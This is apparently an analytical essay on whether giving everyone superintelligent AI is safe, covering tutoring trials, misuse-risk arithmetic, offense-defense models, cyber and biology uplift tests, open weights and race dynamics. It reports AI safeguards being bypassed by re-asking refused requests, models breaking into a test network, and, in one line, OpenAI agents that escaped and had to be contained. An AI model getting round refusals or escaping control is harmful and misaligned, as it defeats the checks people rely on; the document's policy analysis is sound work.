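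Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, founder Sal Khan instead emphasizes the estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Either way, Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy without AI.

The students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% of them tried it, the typical student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days, and consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but that most students don't use it that way. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program that students used for two to five minutes a week instead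 of the planned two 30-minute sessions.

Using AI more doesn't always mean learning more either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, includes one by Franco and colleagues in which students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than other students and did no better on an exam taken without AI.

Teachers may explain the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around the AI, and 69% of students reached the intended 12 hours. In Tennessee the tutor was one click away, and students chose whether to ask it for help. This is only a plausible explanation, because the trials also differed in age groups, software and what the comparison classes were doing.

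Studies differ on which workers benefit most from AI. In a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with most of the benefit going to less experienced and less skilled agents. Oreopoulos and Low cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who gave human tutors live suggestions from an AI and found that the students of the least experienced tutors gained most. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, it helped those who were already doing well, while struggling owners did worse.

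One explanation fits all three. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a problem the customer has already described, so the AI supplies the knowledge a beginner lacks. But a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, and people who are good at business are better at both.

A superintelligent agent might need much less skill from its user. It could notice a student's mistake and step in, or tell a business owner which question to ask. Khan Academy has already redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice. Differences in skill and motivation could then matter less than they do in these trials, and differences in compute could matter more. That would help a struggling student with a generous free allowance more than it would help the tenant, whose problem was the landlord's budget.

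### The objection from poorer countries

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore argue in a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that Zuckerberg treats access as a product feature. In much of Southeast Asia, access depends on reliable electricity, telecommunications and digital skills, which vary widely between Singapore and its neighbors. It also depends on who controls the chips and data centers. A model may not suit people whose language and culture barely appear in its training data, which is one reason Singapore has built its own model, SEA-LION.

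Trajano and Luyt also recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized access to Facebook in developing countries on the grounds that everyone deserved it. In their view, Facebook itself gained the most. United Nations investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt argue that a platform can grow quickly in places where it does little to moderate content, and that harm can grow with it, but they don't claim that the subsidy caused the violence in Myanmar.

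In the Sierra Leone trial, students in one of the world's poorer countries gained from an American company's model, even with two students sharing each device. But someone had to provide the devices and train the teachers, and teachers still reported gaps in ordinary and digital literacy. The trial supports Trajano and Luyt's claim that access is only the baseline, though the students' gains show that access is still worth having.

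The objection about control is harder to answer. A country that relied on Meta's AI in its schools and clinics would have little leverage over the company and none over the US government, which showed in June that it could cut off foreigners' access overnight. Goertzel makes a related complaint, that Zuckerberg's "everyone" comes with export controls and privileged access for American defense and intelligence agencies.

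### How far the replies go

Defenders of Zuckerberg's plan can rightly argue that much of what he describes would make people better off even without equal access. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis from a free AI agent gains just as much if a billionaire gets one sooner. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee program costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand.

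But this reply supports Zuckerberg's claims about prosperity better than his claims about safety. A balance of power depends on how much power people have compared with those who might dominate them. Someone could be healthier and better educated than they are today and still lose every serious conflict with an employer or a government.

Competition between providers is a stronger reply, since a company that mistreats its users may lose them. But this only works if leaving is practical, and an agent that has spent years learning about someone's health, money and family would be hard to replace. Serious Insights therefore wants people to be able to take their data and what their agent has learned to a competitor. Many countries made phone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched for the same reason.

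Rivals may also depend on the same infrastructure. The law professor Goodman (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. Several agents with different names could all run in one company's data centers.

Open weights give users the most independence if they have a suitable machine. Kurir's *Mark Zakerberg želi da proda AI budućnost*, which retells a TechCrunch discussion, reports that the journalist Rebecca Bellan couldn't simply download even Muse Glimmer, Meta's small model, to her MacBook. Muse Spark needs far more powerful hardware, but a union, a university or a legal aid office could buy that hardware and run the model for thousands of people. Open weights may therefore help organizations more than the individuals Zuckerberg writes about.

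Even a legal aid office would have less compute than a large landlord. To address this, Goodman suggests requiring cloud companies to serve all customers without discrimination, much as phone companies do, and to disclose who gets their capacity and at what price. She also suggests that companies building data centers could set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, as American cable companies once had to reserve channels for public use. With enough credits, a legal aid office could match the landlord's thousand attempts without outbidding anyone.

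## Whether broad access helps attackers more than defenders

Cheap compute that lets a legal aid office match a rich landlord would also help a criminal gang. The misuse objection to broad access is that if a billion people have superintelligence, at least one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe, even if nearly all the others use it well.

### The risk from a billion users

Suppose that each of *n* users has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but with a billion users and a *p* of one in a billion, the chance is about 63%. For the chance to be 1%, *p* would have to be about one in 100 billion.

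The formula assumes that users act independently, that *p* stays the same and that nobody tries to stop attackers. Zuckerberg would object most to the last assumption, because he thinks other people with AI would hinder them. He would probably add that *p* should fall as AI helps people secure software and develop cures.

The yearly risk remains large even if the users' chances are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI gives would-be mass murderers no useful help, and that otherwise *p* is two in a billion. The average *p* is still one in a billion, but the users' chances now rise and fall together, and the yearly risk drops from 63% to 43%.

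Defense matters far more. The table again uses a billion independent users and a *p* of one in a billion, but now defenders stop some of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Share of attacks that defenders stop | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 86% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% |

Zuckerberg wants defenders to be stronger than attackers, but they would also have to stop almost every attack that could kill millions of people. A society can live with police who stop 90% of burglaries. If defenders stopped 99% of these far deadlier attacks and there were one attempt a year, the chance of at least one succeeding over 20 years would still be nearly one in five.

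The calculation also leaves out who would have superintelligence if the public didn't. Restricting access to a thousand people cuts the risk about a million-fold only if those people are no more dangerous than the average person. A would-be dictator is much more likely to be among a thousand powerful people than among a thousand chosen at random.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and can't put back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

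Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but Bostrom regards this as luck. If bombs had been easy to make, he thinks, many cities would be gone, because a small fraction of people would have used them out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual". As in the formula, a very rare motive will turn up somewhere if enough people have the means.

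The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone opposes, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

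The more harm a weapon can do, the harder it must be to make for society to stay safe. Bostrom imagines a world where five people with some skill need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Opponents of broad access can cite it, but they should also worry about his general remedies, which are much stronger global governance and much more preventive policing, including constant worldwide surveillance in the worst cases. That would require the kind of concentrated power that Zuckerberg fears.

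He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that scientists wouldn't need to own the machines. An AI company does something similar when it rents out a model and keeps the weights.

### When more resources help the defender

Broad access would strengthen both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines which side benefits when both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, the attacker benefits at first, and the defender benefits as investment keeps growing.

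Equal increases in spending can help a defender more than an attacker. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an attacker can go around the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker can no longer go around it.

Their software model works in a similar way. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it, so the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* useful flaws. The table's second column applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws. The third column drops the assumption that defenders repair everything they find.

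| Flaws each side finds | Useful to the attacker if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws, and does worse as both sides find more. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools for both sides never make the attacker worse off. Whether Zuckerberg is right about cybersecurity could therefore depend on how quickly and completely defenders repair flaws.

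The model also supports his argument when defenders have more compute. If they find 80 of the flaws and attackers find 20, only four of those 20 remain useful to the attackers. People who use the same AI may also find mostly the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender.

But the "defender" in the model is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, and some of them may not do their part. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result holds only if companies invest in defense. For example, a small hospital's computers may stay out of date even if the police have a huge data center.

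The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of attack either. It requires that the defender can cover nearly every weak point and that covering a point makes it safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defense to fail the second condition because some interceptors always miss, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

### Cyberattacks: finding flaws is faster than fixing them

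Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but it reported on December 1 that two had broken in.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the part of the network where the fictional company does its research. AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 over about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 for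 GPT-6 Astra. A gang with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs at $168 each.

Real attackers would find it harder to break in than the models did in this test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But it also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

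Tests on real software and hardware show slower progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

The public can use the Astra models only with safeguards. The results with safeguards off are therefore closer to what attackers could do if OpenAI published the weights, or once someone else publishes an equally strong model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for the research organization Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, doesn't show a further narrowing. GPT-6 Astra was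 in use by September, so if the gap holds, an open-weight model might match its hacking skills around spring 2027.

A few months can make a large difference. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models turned 20 of the flaws into complete attacks, while Kimi K3 didn't manage any, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 completed an attack on an easier simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

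Defenders have also gained. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to examine a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including a setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to contain OpenAI's escaped agents, even though AISI's tests place that model several months behind the best closed models. So a defender with a weaker model can sometimes win, perhaps because the defender controls the network and can shut the intruder out. But The Decoder noted that the defense took real effort, and few organizations have as many AI engineers as Hugging Face.

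Repair is still the slow part of defense. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Many of the reports were new, so the share has probably risen since, but it was far below the half that defenders need in the table. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they can't repair.

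Speed also matters once an attacker is inside a system. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past a series of defenses before anyone detects them. In this model, a small loss of relative speed for the defender raises the risk of a breach as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks would. Defenders can compensate by slowing everything down, such as by requiring a person to approve risky actions, but businesses would lose some of the convenience they bought the AI for.

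Zuckerberg expects that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". If AI could write programs along with mathematical proofs that they lack certain kinds of flaws, defenders would reach the bottom row of the table with full repairs. This seems plausible for new software. But a proof covers only what its author thought to specify, and it won't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Attackers may also be able to exploit old code for several years before it is replaced.

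### Biological attacks: a cure takes longer than a repair

Amodei thinks biology favors the attacker much more strongly. In Anthropic's July statement on why it hadn't signed the open-weights letter, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defense would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program.

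Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the United States didn't authorize it until December, and much of the world waited longer. Nearly all that time went into trials, manufacturing and distribution, so a superintelligent designer could have saved only a few days. Unlike a software repair, which can be copied for almost nothing, a vaccine has to reach billions of people one dose at a time.

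More compute may not help defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an excellent protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

In reply, Zuckerberg proposes controlling physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. That is a good answer if an attacker needs something scarce, as a bomb maker needs plutonium. If Amodei is right that common materials would be enough, a government would have little to control. This disagreement is about facts, so a government could ask trusted biologists to settle it, although it shouldn't publish everything they find.

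Zuckerberg also takes some comfort from how rare such attacks have been. But Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons. Both had the motive and some money, so such attacks may be rare partly because attackers lack the skill, and AI could supply some of it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without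 the usual safety classifiers.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help. Participants with AI tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

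AI helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert results. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

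*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had described the same problem in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". These errors offer another explanation for the trial's result, besides the idea that AI can teach theory but not manual skill. The paper also tested 2026 models and found them more accurate.

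The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. It is weaker evidence about current models, and little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills. A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer mistakes than any of these models, so the trial gives little reason to think that giving everyone access to one would be safe.

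### Open weights and monitored services

A company could let a billion people use superintelligence through a service without publishing its weights. It could watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights has to rely mostly on the model's own refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused to help with hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

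The safeguards on closed models are far from perfect. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general way around them had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. An attacker who gets through may also have only a short time before the company notices.

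Access through a service also has drawbacks for defenders. Fable 5's guardrails, for example, got in the way of Hugging Face's emergency work. Companies can reduce this problem by vetting customers in advance and giving security teams a less restricted version, as Anthropic now does. Open weights would still be better for an organization that the company doesn't recognize or whose government the company distrusts.

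Amodei doesn't want to ban open weights. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and says that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop terrorists, who don't usually operate through legitimate businesses. He proposes mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be worldwide and include China to be effective, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too.

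This position is sensible if testers treat closed and open-weight models differently. They can test a closed model with its safeguards in place, but they should assume that attackers will remove an open-weight model's safeguards and train it further, and should try to do the same.

Developers can also make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data filtered to remove biology text that people could misuse. Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the dangerous subjects without reducing their performance on anything else, and 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge failed to do so. In October, AISI reported that filtering was also effective for models that work with proteins, but that further training could undo it in some cases.

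Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because a model that is very good at ordinary programming can work out much of what was filtered out. Defenders also need a model that understands attacks, so removing this knowledge would deprive them of it too.

### Private mode and the detection of misuse

Meta's proposed private mode would fall between a monitored service and open weights. Meta could still update or withdraw the model, but couldn't see what anyone was doing with it. Zuckerberg compares this to the encryption on WhatsApp. But someone who receives a threatening WhatsApp message can report it, while a conversation with an AI agent has no other person in it who could report misuse.

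The private mode could include an automatic filter that refused dangerous requests without reporting them. But if Meta kept its privacy promise, it wouldn't learn that the same person had made 500 such requests, or had split a dangerous project into many questions that looked harmless. For sensitive parts of biology, Meta could offer a less capable model in private mode and let scientists who need a more capable one identify themselves to use it. This would make a small exception to the "fully private" promise, but nearly everyone could still discuss their health, money and family in private.

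Monitoring creates a different danger, because a company that stored billions of people's conversations with their AI agents would have the records a secret police force would want. People who fear government tyranny more than terrorism might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of misuse to avoid creating such records.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can give a model to defenders first and to everyone else later, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. Zuckerberg's plan to lend unfinished models to the government would have a similar effect.

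Giving defenders early access to a strong model works well for widely used software. If Mozilla uses the model to repair Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never use the model. A small group of defenders can therefore protect billions of people. Early access does much less for an organization with old equipment that no longer receives updates.

Holding a model back gives defenders a head start only until a rival releases a similar one. If Anthropic held a model back for a year and somebody else published the weights of a similar one after six months, the defenders would have six months. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that enforcing a ban on such models would be futile and that people should start preparing for them now. Even someone who favors restrictions should accept the need to prepare, because defenders will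 have to fix security flaws whether or not the restrictions hold. They will also have to repeat the work, since each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed.

In biology, a six-month head start might give defenders enough time to improve the screening of DNA orders, but not to build vaccine factories or prepare for an unknown virus. A developer could give defenders a strong model for several months, then publish a version that repairs software well but wasn't trained on the dangerous biology. Scientists who needed that knowledge could apply to use the complete model through a monitored service. But if further training could cheaply restore the missing biology, the developer would have to keep the weights of both versions private.

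## Whether broad access makes the race more dangerous

The race objection to broad access is that sharing strong models helps followers catch up, which leaves the leader less time to be careful. A company that is a year ahead can spend part of that year finding out whether its next model is safe, but a company that is a week ahead may feel that it can't. A shorter lead also gives defenders less time with a strong model before attackers can get one like it, because a developer can reserve a model for defenders only while it is ahead of its rivals.

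### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is an early statement of the objection. He uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific insights. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligence.

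Bostrom sees two dangers in such a close race. One is that nobody can pause without risking falling behind. If a system needs six more months of work on its controls after everything else is finished, a company that does this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The other is that nobody can use controls that weaken the product without the same risk, for instance if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

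A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to wait, the chance that all of them would wait would be 59% in a group of five, but only 12% in a group of 20. A government could order every developer in its own country to wait, but it couldn't order developers in other countries to do so.

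Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good, and he would like outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also accepts that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, the outcome that most concerns Zuckerberg.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

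Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the top two affect the result. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can win by taking fewer precautions. The runner-up has two options:

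- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead. Winning is then worth about *s* − lead, because that is the chance that its own AI works.

The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − lead is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = lead/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

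For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows what happens if the leader shares its technology.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
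|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Sharing shortens the lead | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Enmity also falls somewhat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Enmity falls as much as the lead did | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity falls further | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Broad access can therefore raise or lower the danger. It shortens the lead, which makes the leader less careful. But it may also reduce enmity, because a team that expects to use the winner's AI loses less if a rival wins, and so has less reason to take risks. The danger falls only if enmity shrinks proportionally more than the lead.

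Sharing could also bring more teams into the race. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when more teams compete.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% in that case, 75% if each team knows only its own capability, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Real companies have a fairly good idea of their own abilities, so openness about capabilities would slightly reduce the risk in this example. It would increase the risk if skill mattered much more than cutting corners.

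These numbers show the direction of each effect and aren't forecasts. A lead of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any number of months. The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Every precaution slows a team down. In reality, some safety work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell.
- No government sets a minimum level of safety.
- Outsiders can't make safety cheaper. With open weights, they might find methods that the leader could use.
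- All teams feel the same enmity towards one another, although an American company may fear the Chinese government much more than it fears another American company.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The better open-weight models are, the more they shorten the lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a single index. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

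| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until the next open-weight release. By December 3, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the true lag could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

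Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months as of October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's average for the year so far, measured across many tests, was four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, the private tests are more reliable.

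Recent reports disagree about whether the leading models' advantage will shrink or grow. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, which advocates open models. Mozilla measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and found that this doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is hard to believe because their developers learn so much from the leaders. Two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicted that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, because they were losing access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

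If the best open model is 93 days behind the best closed one, it could be well ahead by the end of Bostrom's six-month pause. Even Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is almost half of that lag.

But in the race model the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, and the runner-up is another closed developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are usually only a few months apart, so publishing a model that is three to six months old doesn't shorten the lead much. The objection would be far stronger if one of them published its best model.

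Open weights also help followers less than Bostrom's kind of openness would, because they don't reveal how a developer trained its model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

Open weights help more groups get close to the frontier, and those groups may be less careful. The Next Web raised this worry in an August article, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which also said that the White House's voluntary testing program reportedly didn't cover open-source models. A group trying to catch up could then skip checks that the leader had agreed to.

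### Distillation and other ways to catch up

A developer can also help trailing competitors without publishing weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or distill the leaders' models.

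Epoch AI thinks distillation helps them most. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. On difficult science questions it scored 62%, compared with R1's 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Distillation therefore transfers some abilities much better than others, and a model's size limits how much it can learn this way.

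The evidence on how much compute distillation saves overall is patchy. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Followers still have to do much of their own training, especially training by trial and error. Amodei similarly wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but can't bring it level.

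Distillation weakens the case that open weights are the main problem, because a follower can collect outputs from any service that sells access to a strong model and train its own model on them. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, a closed model, while about 4 billion were enough to distill R1. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation, and companies now hide more of their models' reasoning from users.

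The surest way for a lab to protect its lead is to keep its best models private or sell them only to selected customers. Epoch AI mentions this as a limit on distillation. But doing so also concentrates power the most, and Zuckerberg considers labs keeping powerful models for themselves the most dangerous scenario.

Even if a company kept a model's workings completely secret, others would soon build similar models. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several rivals built their own within months, partly because they now knew that such a model was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

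### American companies that use Chinese models

If cheap Chinese models took enough customers from the leading American AI companies, those companies would have less money for compute and more reason to rush out new products. Many American firms use these models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Price is a large part of the appeal. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

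OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of models. Chinese models' share of companies' token use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in early July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

This doesn't mean that 63% of American companies' AI use is Chinese, because OpenRouter has customers in many countries and most people who use Claude don't go through it. Tokens from cheap models also bring in little money. Closed developers received 96% of the spending on models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though their share may have fallen since.

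Companies also often use both open and closed models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed AI and 57% use open models. Some organizations avoid Chinese models for legal reasons or to protect their brand.

So far, the pressure on the leaders' income seems modest. Amodei also thinks American businesses' use of Chinese models is irrelevant to his greatest fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

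### Does sharing make rivals less hostile?

In the race model, the case for sharing depends on whether sharing reduces enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce it, along with building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They assume that sharing has this effect and don't test it. The release of Kimi K3 in July gives some indication of what can happen, but it is only one case.

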